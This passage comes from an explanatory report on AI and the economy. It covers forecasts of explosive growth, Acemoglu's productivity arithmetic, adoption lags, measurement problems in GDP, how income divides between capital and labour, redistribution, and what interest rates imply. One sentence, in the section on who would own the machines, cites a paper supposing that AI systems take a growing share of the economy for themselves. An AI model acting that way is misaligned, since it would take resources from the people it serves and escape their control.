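4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology then advances explosively.

If each of the five had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only about a third. The true odds are probably better, because AI that could automate research could probably automate much other work too.

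### How well the five assumptions stand up

Explosive growth may not require automating the whole economy. Potlogea and Ho found that growth in the GATE model passes 20 percent once AI can do about 30 percent of tasks. But automation has to be fast. At the average pace in American business since 1950, machines would need about 21 years to take over 30 percent of the tasks that people still do.

People may spend their extra income on things that machines do not fully produce, which could limit growth. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, services that people value because a person provides them, and goods that need scarce physical inputs. If half of all spending goes to such things and their output does not grow, output of everything else has to grow by 20 percent a year for GDP to grow by 10 percent. The general-purpose AI that Bayesian Investor expects could take over the messy jobs, but it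 would not help where customers want a human being or where land is the scarce input.

If workers lost their wages, whether anyone could buy the output would depend on who received the income instead. Some firms are willing to build ahead of demand. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5 percent of US GDP. But all other private investment has fallen from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Firms are not yet expanding the rest of the economy as double-digit growth would require.

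Cyberattacks look like the weakest of the five objections. An attack that shut down a tenth of the economy for a month would cost about 0.8 percent of a year's output. Similar losses every year would lower output but barely change its growth rate. To cut growth from 20 percent to 10, attacks would have to destroy a further 8 percent of output each year. The threat of attacks could do more damage indirectly, by making firms reluctant to give AI access to payment systems or power grids.

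Explosive growth may not require explosive progress in technology. By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, cheap enough machine workers would be sufficient, so research matters most if they are expensive. Outside mathematics and software, there is little sign so far that technological progress has sped up. In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Shenk (2026), a researcher at the RAND think tank, saw no upturn in patents per American researcher and no drop in the time it takes to approve a drug.

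### Acemoglu's calculation

In 2024, Acemoglu estimated how much automation ten years can bring, and his estimate is one of the lowest. He used a standard rule of growth accounting: when some tasks become cheaper, productivity rises by their share of GDP multiplied by the percentage saving in their cost.

| Step | Figure | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 20% of tasks |
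| Share of these worth automating within ten years | 23% | 4.6% of tasks |
| Saving in labour cost on each | 27% | – |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 15.4% saving in total cost |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 4.6% × 15.4% | 0.71% |

The 20 percent comes from a 2023 study of which tasks language models could speed up. The 23 percent comes from computer vision research on how much of the work that AI could do was worth automating. The 27 percent is the average result of two experiments with early AI tools. In one, customer-support staff became 14 percent more productive, and in the other, people spent 40 percent less time on writing tasks.

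Acemoglu considers even 0.71 percent generous, because these experiments covered what he calls easy tasks. Shenk explains that an easy task has an objective measure of success and a simple link between action and result, as in computing a tax return. Diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers has neither. Acemoglu expects AI to do no better than the average person at such work, since it can only imitate what people do. Korinek, whose scenarios reach 18 percent growth, instead treats difficulty as a continuous scale, with AI mastering progressively harder tasks.

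Progress since 2024 has weakened part of this distinction. djbinder counts the proof of the Riemann hypothesis among the AI results of 2026, and finding it was far from a simple step from action to result. But a computer can check a proof, so this case does not show that AI can excel at tasks where success is hard to measure.

The 27 percent labour saving now looks too low for some kinds of work. Anthropic's research staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, and even a doubling would cut the labour needed by 50 percent. The 23 percent is also doubtful, because the computer-vision study included the cost of building a system for each job, while one general model can now do many jobs. The 20 percent figure for the share of tasks AI could affect has held up better. Korinek and colleagues put that share at only 14 percent in mid-2026, although their definition differs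 from Acemoglu's, and recent progress has done little to automate physical work.

More optimistic assumptions alone do not produce explosive growth. If AI could affect half of all tasks, half of those were worth automating, and the labour saving was 50 percent, the same multiplication would give a gain of 7.1 percent over ten years. That is ten times Acemoglu's figure, but only 0.7 percentage points a year. Much faster growth would have to come from what the calculation leaves out, mainly faster research, entirely new products, and the extra capital that firms would build. The rule is also accurate only for small changes, so it is a poor guide to an economy where machines do most of the work.

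### How long adoption takes

American factories could buy electricity starting in the 1880s. Yet the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899. Their share took about another 20 years to reach half.

The delay came from the layout of factories built for steam. One large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Many owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor but kept the shafts, which saved little. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and use lighter, single-storey buildings. Many firms needed a new factory to do this, and they waited until the old one wore out.

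Shenk puts the whole process at 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers. If AI raised output tenfold, growth would average 26 percent a year over ten years, 12 percent over 20, and 6 percent over 40.

AI could spread faster than either. It runs on computers and networks that firms already have, and Shenk notes that it could automate some of the work of complying with regulations. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, report that consumers and firms are adopting it rapidly. But most firms still use it lightly or not at all, and Shenk cites Census Bureau data showing use below 10 percent in most industries.

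Some of the remaining delay is legal and administrative rather than technical. AI reads medical images more accurately than most radiologists, according to Shenk, but a hospital that wants to rely on it has to deal with medical-device rules, insurers' payment codes and state licensing boards. AI can prepare the paperwork quickly, but legislators and courts still have to settle who pays when the system misses a tumour. Health care is about 18 percent of US GDP, so slow adoption there would hold back overall growth.

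Moll and Imas suspect that people in the AI industry extrapolate from their own surroundings. A programmer whose work has changed completely in two years may find it hard to imagine how little has changed in a nursing home.

### Power, land and permits

The AI industry already needs very large physical inputs. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a data-centre campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion, two thirds of it for computing equipment. He projects that US companies will complete 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032. Together with work on later projects, this would cost an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the canals, railways or highways took. If the 183 gigawatts ran continuously, they would use about 1,600 terawatt-hours a year, more than a third of current US electricity use. Van Nieuwerburgh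 considers reliable power, transmission lines and suitable sites as important to the expansion as better chips and models.

Rising prices suggest that suppliers are struggling to keep up with demand. Carollo and colleagues found that the cost of memory chips and other inputs to data centres had risen enough to push up overall inflation. Furman reports that, after adjusting for construction costs, spending on non-residential buildings other than data centres and power facilities fell by 13 percent in a year, and spending on factories fell by 22 percent. These declines probably reflect higher interest rates as well as a shortage of workers and materials.

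These inputs limit how fast the economy can grow more than how large it can eventually become. Erdil and Besiroglu think the use of land and energy could still rise about a hundredfold. But at 30 percent annual growth, anyone planning a power line that takes a decade to approve and build would have to plan for an economy 14 times its present size. The International Energy Agency found in 2021 that major mines had taken more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to first production, and in 16 years such an economy would grow 67-fold. AI could help geologists find ore and engineers design the mine, but the permits, roads and digging would still take time. New medicines face a similar wait during clinical trials.

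In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, Besiroglu points out that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10 percent a year. They had to build power plants, ports and roads at that pace, so building that fast is possible, although many of them could import fuel, ore and machinery.

Conversable Economist observes that more machines also do not produce more land. Firms can use land more intensively by building upwards or growing food indoors, but beach houses and city-centre flats would remain scarce. Richer buyers would bid up their prices, which would raise landowners' incomes without adding to real output.

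### What GDP leaves out

Economists cannot add up loaves, haircuts and software directly, so they calculate real GDP growth by weighting each product's growth by its share of spending. A speaker on Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours* podcast pointed out that real GDP therefore "is not a quantity". When new goods appear, the weights change, and a given rise in GDP no longer corresponds to a fixed amount of anything.

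Free products have no weight in GDP. Suppose a woman who used to pay a lawyer $200 to check a contract now gets equally good advice from a free chatbot. She is $200 better off, but GDP initially falls by $200. It recovers if she spends the money on something else and the lawyer finds other work. Even then, GDP includes only the new purchase, although she also has the advice.

Better products cause a different problem because statisticians have to measure how much they have improved. If a program becomes twice as useful at the same price, statisticians should treat this as a fall in price. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. To the extent that official price indexes miss the value of those features, they record better software as inflation, and measured real growth is too low.

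GDP is also "gross", meaning that statisticians do not subtract the wear on capital. When a company replaces worn-out chips, the purchase counts as investment even though the company has no more computing capacity than before. Rapid replacement of AI chips can therefore make GDP overstate the income people have available to spend.

If these errors made output growth of 30 percent a year look like 5 percent, the economy after ten years would be more than eight times as large as the official figures implied. Errors that large would be hard to miss if the growth were in factories, homes or energy, but they are easier to imagine if most of the gains come as free advice, entertainment and medical knowledge. People could then be far better off while GDP grew at an ordinary pace, and forecasts of 3 percent and 30 percent might partly describe the same future.

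### What the accounts show for 2026

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), released on 25 November. An annual rate shows how much GDP would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year, and GDP actually rose by about 1.1 percent over the three months. These rates vary widely from quarter to quarter. In the last quarter of 2025, the rate was only 0.2 percent, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

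Output per hour worked, or labour productivity, rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December. Unlike total factor productivity (A), this measure also rises when workers simply have more equipment. Longer periods give a calmer picture:

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
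| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity is growing faster than in the 2010s, but barely faster than its average since 1947. Carollo and colleagues conclude that most of the pickup began before generative AI spread, and that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far. They expect large and lasting effects eventually. They finished most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

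The construction boom is much easier to see. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate for the third quarter, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and software investment at 9.6 percent, while home building shrank by 3.3 percent. But much of the equipment comes from abroad. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add an imported chip as investment and subtract it as an import. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn finds that computer and software investment added about as much to GDP in the third quarter as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

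Furman estimated the wider effect with the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy. By the third quarter, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, and Furman assumed that 75 percent of it went on imports. The model also accounts for higher demand raising interest rates and discouraging other investment. In this estimate, GDP is about 0.3 percent higher than it would have been without the boom, or little more than a tenth of a percentage point a year since mid-2024. Adding the extra spending by people whose shares have risen brings the total to 0.6 percent.

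These figures leave out any gains from using AI, which Furman thinks are beginning to appear but are small and debatable. Acemoglu's method gives a rough idea of their size. If AI touches 1.4 percent of work, as Korinek and colleagues estimate, and cuts the cost of that work by 15.4 percent, productivity rises by about 0.2 percent. If it halves the cost, the gain is 0.7 percent. The lower figure would be almost impossible to detect in the national accounts, because the government changed its estimate of GDP by about as much when it revised a single quarter between October and November.

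## How income would divide between capital and labour

An economy's income goes either to workers, as wages and benefits, or to owners of capital and land, as profits, interest and rent. In the United States, labour's share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, according to official figures in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). That fall came before generative AI. Trammell and Korinek report that data up to 2025 show at most modest increases in capital's share, which other causes can easily explain.

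Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios for 2030 from a labour share of 60 percent. In the most extreme scenario, the labour share falls 15 points to 45 percent in about three and a half years. It fell 9 points in the 32 years to 2019. Compared with what would have happened without AI, GDP in this scenario is 32 percent higher, wages in office and professional jobs are 11.5 percent lower, and other wages are 34 percent higher. Workers as a group earn almost exactly the same as they would have without AI, so nearly the whole gain goes to owners of capital.

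Wages can rise even if labour's share of income falls. If output quadruples while labour's share drops from 60 to 20 percent, workers' total income rises by a third.

### The cost of a machine as a ceiling on wages

If a machine can do a job as well as a person, no employer needs to pay the person more than the machine costs a year. Suppose a robot's price is $50,000. If it loses 20 percent of its value each year, and its owner could have earned 10 percent by investing the money elsewhere, owning it costs $10,000 in lost value and $5,000 in forgone returns. Power and repairs add $5,000, bringing the total to $20,000 a year. Someone who earned $60,000 for the same work would have to accept $20,000 or find work that robots cannot do.

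The ceiling that computing costs place on wages can be high at first. If chips are so scarce that renting enough computing to replace a lawyer costs $300,000 a year, AI does not yet threaten a lawyer's $200,000 salary. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, expect computing to earn very high returns until firms have built enough of it, which may take a long time.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) models the long-run case as Y = A·F(K, L + M), where M is the number of machine workers. Because M is added to L, one more person contributes exactly as much as one more machine worker. Korinek compares this with farming societies before the Industrial Revolution, when land was scarce, people were plentiful, and most earned just enough to survive. Industry made labour the scarce input and average pay rose about twentyfold, but machines that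 could do everything would end that scarcity.

### Why wages can rise before they fall

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 1,000 machines. A machine does as much as a person at any task it can do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5, so every task is essential. The table uses Korinek and Suh's production formula to show what happens as machines become able to do more tasks while the numbers of workers and machines stay fixed.

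| Share of tasks machines can do | Total output | Wage per worker | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 364 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 719 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 962 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 1,099 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 1,100 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation helps workers at first, because plentiful machines take over some tasks and people can concentrate on the rest, where labour is the bottleneck. Once more than about 70 percent of tasks are automated, so many workers crowd into the few remaining tasks that each additional worker adds less and less to output. From 91 percent on, there are more than enough people for those tasks. The surplus workers do the same tasks as machines, and everyone is paid what a machine earns for its owner.

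Building more machines raises wages as long as some tasks still need people. With 90 percent of tasks automated, increasing the number of machines from 1,000 to 10,000 would raise the wage from 1.2 to about 30. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. In this example, people stay scarce at 90 percent automation if there are more than 9 machines per worker, and at 99 percent if there are more than 99, but no number of machines keeps them scarce at 100 percent.

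They simulate four versions of this race. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise by about 2% a year, like output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the end |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
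| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

With the model's settings, a collapse leaves the wage about 64 percent below its starting level. In the last scenario, the wage recovers because firms eventually build enough machines to make labour scarce again.

If some human tasks always remain, long-run wages depend on how fast firms automate compared with how fast they can add capital. In Korinek and Suh's model, capital can eventually grow by 18 percent a year, and their formulas then give these rates:

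| Remaining tasks automated each year | Output growth | Wage growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 12% | 18% | 12% |
| 15% | 18% | 6% |
| More than 18% | 18% | None, after a collapse |

At 12 percent, wages double about every six years, yet labour's share shrinks towards zero because output grows even faster. (Korinek and Suh write that the share tends to one in this case, but their own growth rates imply zero.)

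Capital can grow by 18 percent a year only if people invest 56 percent of output. If they invest 25 percent and the other settings stay the same, capital can grow by only 2.5 percent a year. Wages would then eventually collapse if firms automated more than 2.5 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that private business as a whole has automated more slowly than that since 1950, while the computer industry has automated faster.

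Scarce natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh assume that land and minerals earn 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years. Trammell and Korinek point out that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income today and that this share is not clearly rising, so the effect may come later and more slowly.

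Trammell and Korinek also question how far wages would later fall. People and machines mostly do different tasks today, so current data cannot show how much a person would add to output in an economy where both did the same ones. Several answers fit the data equally well. They therefore consider the initial rise in wages a robust result, but not the later fall to a low level.

### What decides labour's share

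Labour's share of income depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labour as a whole. If σ is above 1, labour's share falls towards zero as capital accumulates. The table shows what happens if labour starts with 60 percent of income and capital per worker rises tenfold while nothing else changes.

| σ between capital and labour | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
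| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 94% |
| 1 | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 60% |
| 2 | 3.5 times | 1.9 times | 32% |
| Perfect substitutes | 4.6 times | Unchanged | 13% |

When σ is 2, wages almost double while labour's share almost halves. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labour's share if σ between workers and AI is above 1, but it lowers the wage only if σ is above 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to other capital. If α is one third and the amount of other capital does not change, more AI raises wages and lowers labour's share for any σ between 1 and 3.

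Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would almost certainly drive labour's share towards zero. They find two main exceptions. If AI automated only research, people would still be needed in production and keep a positive share. Labour's share could also hold steady if machines could be built without human labour but consumer goods could not. They set this case aside because it requires σ in consumer goods to be exactly 1.

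The effect on wages is much less clear. Adding robots is like adding immigrants with the same skills as the existing population, in that wages return to where they started once there is enough equipment for everybody. But better robots can draw capital away from people. An investor who used to buy tractors for farm workers may instead buy robots that farm alone, leaving the workers with fewer tractors. In Trammell and Korinek's example, where equipment earns a third of the income in workplaces that employ people, wages rise only if productivity there grows more than half as fast as the productivity of robots.

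### When machines can do all essential work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, divides work into two kinds. To keep growing, an economy needs more "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy or running infrastructure, but not more "supplementary" work, which may include crafts, hospitality and live performance. Restrepo assumes that AI can do any job with enough computing and that the supply of computing grows without limit. Under these assumptions, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, possibly alongside people. Some supplementary work may be left entirely to people, because computing is more valuable elsewhere.

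A person who competes with AI earns the value of the computing it would take to do the same work. If a surgeon's work took ten times as much computing as a cashier's, the surgeon would earn ten times as much. People in supplementary jobs, which firms have not automated, earn less than the value of the computing needed to replace them, since otherwise firms would automate those jobs too. So wages stay above zero but stop rising with output, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

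Under Restrepo's assumptions, labour's share of income can be no larger than human brains' share of all the computing power in the economy. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, and that this stock of chips was doubling about every ten months. If that pace continued, machine workers would outnumber the world's 3.6 billion human workers by nine to one after about ten years, and labour's share could then be at most 10 percent.

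Restrepo also argues that total wages cannot fall below their level in an economy without AI. If a group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would earn what people earned before. But if markets already organise production as efficiently as possible, the move cannot raise total output. So these workers must contribute and earn at least as much in the AI economy.

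This works only if the zone needs nothing from outside. Restrepo notes that the argument fails if the workers have to compete with AI firms for scarce resources such as land. Tractors and buildings raise a similar problem, because people in the zone would pay more to use them if AI pushed up the return on capital. This is how wages can collapse in Korinek and Suh's model without contradicting Restrepo's floor. In the example with 1,000 machines, the wage ends at 1.0, the same as with no automation, but far below the peak of 4.7. Today's wages are already higher because machines make labour scarce, and workers could lose that gain without their pay falling below the floor.

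If computing power limits automation, pay in each occupation changes gradually as firms get enough of it to automate more tasks. But if software is the limit, pay can drop suddenly when AI masters the last task in an occupation.

### Work that buyers want a person to do

Restrepo's ceiling on wages assumes that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human being. Restrepo defends this by asking whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". The argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients mostly want to get well, but less so for football matches or religious services, where the human participants are part of what people come for.

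Trammell and Korinek list childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI as areas where demand for people may last. They compare human workers with horses and sailboats, which do a much smaller share of the world's work than they once did, although total spending on them has not approached zero. Korinek and Suh add that a society could reserve some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people. With enough reserved jobs, wages could keep growing even after AI could do everything.

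Such preferences would not have to be very strong to matter. If buyers always spent 10 percent of their income on work done by people, labour's share could not fall below 10 percent, and wages would rise with output. If output grew tenfold while labour's share fell from today's 60 percent to 10 percent, workers' total income would still rise by 67 percent.

Income from work might be very unequal, because a few athletes and musicians can entertain the whole world but a nursery teacher can look after only a few children. In Korinek and Suh's model, when workers differ in skill, automation can leave a shrinking group of "superstar" workers whose pay keeps rising, while most other people's work loses much of its value.

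### Whether lost wages would destroy demand

Citrini Research, a firm that writes for investors, argued in a February 2026 essay that replacing workers with AI would destroy demand. Companies that replaced their staff would save money, but the former staff would spend less. Other companies would then lose sales and cut costs by replacing their own staff, so the economy could produce more while fewer people could afford what it produced.

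The standard reply is that, as a matter of accounting, whatever a buyer pays becomes someone's income. Suppose a firm charges a customer $100 and pays $60 of it in wages. If AI can do the work for $10, the firm saves $50. It can keep this as profit or cut its price by $50, which leaves the customer with that much to spend on something else. The $10 goes to the companies that supply the AI, and then to their workers and owners. Total demand falls only if the people who end up with the money neither spend nor invest it.

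Shifting income from workers to shareholders can reduce total spending for a while, because rich shareholders usually spend less of an extra dollar than workers do, and investment may not rise quickly enough to fill the gap. Korinek and colleagues leave this effect out of their scenarios, so the 12 percent unemployment in the extreme one could be too low. But a central bank can cut interest rates, and a government can send people money. Explosive growth would also require enormous investment in machines, which would absorb much of what shareholders save.

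In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas examined several models in which automation might shrink the economy. In one, automation makes people who already have savings better off but leaves later generations worse off. Imas concluded that the conditions for negative growth are probably too extreme to occur in practice, though growth could still be disappointing. If wages collapsed, the lasting change would be in what the economy produces, with fewer cars and restaurant meals for former workers and more data centres and luxury goods.

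### Who would own the machines

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, argues that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Until now, each extra machine has been worth less without more people to use it, so when the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports the view that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. If AI removes the need for workers, returns will no longer fall in this way.

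Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, if everyone has the same amount, to 1, if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which would contribute little to an automated economy. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might reach 0.95. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

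Differences in saving would widen the gap further. Two families might start with equal wealth and earn 20 percent a year on it. If one reinvests 90 percent of that income and the other reinvests half, the first will be about eight times as rich after 30 years. Rich investors can also buy into fast-growing private companies that are closed to most people. The share of US corporate capital in private companies rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent by 2025. Because nobody could earn a fortune by working, people's wealth would depend mostly on what they inherited and how much of it they saved.

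For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, largely by bringing in machinery and methods that make their workers more productive. If production no longer needs workers, poor countries lose this way of catching up, and their incomes relative to rich countries depend mainly on how much capital they start with. Oil and minerals would help some of them, but all natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income.

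*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers a worse possibility, in which AI systems take a growing share of the economy for themselves. In that case, neither workers nor human owners would receive the gains.

### Taxing and sharing capital income

Trammell and Patel propose a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They would also tax large inheritances heavily and top up small ones. Countries would have to cooperate, because a factory that needs no local workers can operate almost anywhere, and investors would build new ones wherever taxes were lowest. They concede that the tax would slow growth, since an automated economy grows by reinvesting its income.

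*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) disputes both the forecast and the remedy. It argues that labour's share can reach zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people or capital keeps growing faster than wages forever. Capital can keep growing that way only if each new machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and the return savers require. If AI equipment loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers require 3 percent, each new machine must return at least 33 percent, no matter how many already exist. If returns fall below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 percent.

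A 30 percent loss is plausible for chips but far too high for buildings or power lines. The objection also applies to explosive growth, because an economy that stops accumulating capital cannot keep growing by building machine workers. A capital share of 80 percent would still produce most of the inequality that Trammell and Patel describe.

Albrecht argues against the tax on the grounds that workers would end up paying it. If savers insist on a 4 percent return after tax, a 20 percent tax on returns means capital must earn 5 percent before tax. Firms then build fewer machines, and workers with less equipment produce and earn less. This objection is serious as long as production needs both workers and machines. It is weaker once machines are perfect substitutes for workers, because wages then no longer depend on the number of machines, although the tax would still slow growth.

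Albrecht cites the economist Basil Halperin's point that governments could still share the income by taxing consumption or land. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving, but they say ownership would still become more concentrated. Land and other natural resources earn too little for a tax on them to reduce inequality much. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns.

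The amount of redistribution needed to compensate workers depends heavily on economic growth. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) argues that if AI brings growth of 5, 10 or 15 percent a year, compensating workers is a "surprisingly modest" problem, even if AI displaces a great many of them. The table shows what share of capital income would have to be transferred to workers to restore their total income to its starting level if labour's share of income fell from 60 to 20 percent over ten years.

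| Growth per year | Workers' total income after ten years | Capital income needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −59% | 37% |
| 5% | −46% | 21% |
| 10% | −14% | 4% |
| 15% | +35% | None |

At 5 percent growth, the transfer is still more than a fifth of all capital income, which is substantial. At 10 percent growth or more, it is small. But these transfers would only keep workers as a group from becoming poorer than they were at the start. At 15 percent growth, workers would need no transfer, even though the income of capital owners would have risen eightfold.

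## Why expected growth should raise interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If many people expect this, they lend less and try to borrow more, so interest rates rise. Long-term interest rates may therefore indicate how much growth investors expect.

The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this idea to AI in an online essay in January 2023, then developed it into a paper that they were still revising in June 2026. Their argument has four steps:

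1. Investors who expect AI to cause explosive growth expect to be so rich later that an extra dollar will be worth little to them. If they expect AI to kill everyone, an extra dollar later is worth nothing.
2. In both cases they save less and borrow more, which pushes up long-term interest rates.
3. Long-term interest rates, after inflation, are low. The US 30-year rate ended 2022 at 1.6 percent.
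4. Bond prices reflect what well-informed investors believe, and such investors are usually a good guide to the future.

Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were decisively rejecting transformative AI within ten years and did not think it especially likely within 30 to 50. If the investors were wrong, anyone who knew better could profit by betting on higher rates. Rates have risen since 2022, so the third step needs new figures.

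To defend the fourth step, Chow and colleagues estimated that if rates were 3 percentage points too low, about $1 trillion was at stake in long-term US government bonds alone, so investors had a strong incentive to correct them. They also noted that after the Challenger explosion, share prices suggest that investors identified the company responsible before any definite information was public. But predicting the economy decades ahead is a different task from identifying who made a faulty part, and Chow and colleagues themselves called for more tests of how well markets forecast over long periods.

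### The interest-rate formula

The real interest rate, r, is the interest rate after inflation. Someone who lends $100 for a year at 5 percent while prices rise by 2 percent can buy about 3 percent more at the end. In the United States, investors read long-term real rates from TIPS, government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. A bond's yield is the yearly return from buying it at today's price and holding it until it matures, so when the price falls, the yield rises.

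Suppose a woman spends $50,000 this year and expects to spend $100,000 next year. If being twice as rich makes an extra dollar worth half as much to her, she will lend a dollar only if she gets two back, which is an interest rate of 100 percent. In general, a saver is content when the price today of a dollar next year equals what that dollar will be worth to her:

e^(−r) = e^(−ρ−h) · E[(C₁/C₀)^(−γ)]

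C₀ and C₁ are her consumption this year and next, and E is the average over everything that might happen. If possible growth rates follow a bell curve, this condition becomes

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²v + h

The first term, ρ, measures impatience. People prefer having something now to having it in a year, even if they will be no richer by then. Economists often set ρ at about 1 percent.

In the second term, g is the expected growth of consumption and γ is risk aversion, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to someone as they get richer. If γ is 1, doubling consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, and if γ is 2, it cuts the value to a quarter. Economists usually choose values of γ between 0.5 and 5.

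The third term is negative because uncertainty makes people save as a precaution. Here v is the variance of growth, the square of its typical variation. If growth usually varies by 2 percentage points and γ is 2, the term lowers the interest rate by only 0.08 points. If growth could easily be 20 points higher or lower than expected, the term lowers the rate by 8 points, enough to cancel the effect of 4 points of extra growth.

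The last term, h, is the yearly chance of human extinction. A lender who sees a 1 percent chance that nobody will be alive to collect the debt wants about 1 percentage point more in interest. Chow and colleagues give the example of a person who thinks humanity has a 50 percent chance of dying out within a year. That person expects to repay only half of any loan, so borrowing looks attractive at any interest rate below 100 percent. The prospect of a disaster that people survive lowers interest rates, because they would be poorer afterwards and would need their savings.

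Some evidence, reviewed in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), suggests that people do save less if they expect to die early. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which typically kills by about 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But these studies concern risks to individuals, and Chow and colleagues found essentially no research on how a threat to everybody affects interest rates.

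Expecting growth and expecting extinction both raise r, so a high real rate could mean that investors expect either one from AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, call the two extremes "bliss" and "doom" and show that, in their model, one cannot tell them apart from asset prices, because in both cases investors have no use for the money when a bond pays out.

Chow and colleagues find that growth still raises real rates in models where people cannot borrow freely or where each generation lives for a limited time. The link fails in other models. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes one in which growth rises to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

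### If investors were certain

Suppose γ is 1, impatience is 1 percent, and investors see no uncertainty and no risk of extinction. Growth of 2 percent a year then implies a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. Real rates never went above 5 percent in the historical data that Chow and colleagues collected from inflation-linked bonds.

The conclusion holds for other values of γ. Growth of 30 percent implies a real rate of about 16 percent if γ is 0.5 and more than 60 percent if γ is 2.

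Bond prices would fall drastically. A bond that makes a single payment of $100 after 30 years costs $41 at a yield of 3 percent and 3 cents at a yield of 31 percent.

### Firms that compete for funds

Firms, as well as savers, would push interest rates up. If a $50,000 machine worker earns its owner $20,000 a year after all costs, the return is 40 percent, so a firm can profit by borrowing at any lower rate to buy one. If there are more such projects than savings can fund, firms bid against each other for loans and the interest rate rises.

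Returns could be higher still. At an ordinary saving rate of 25 percent, a fully automated economy grows by 30 percent a year only if each dollar of capital produces about $1.40 of output a year, a return of 135 percent after depreciation. People offered that return would probably save much more than 25 percent of their income, which would lower the return but speed up growth further.

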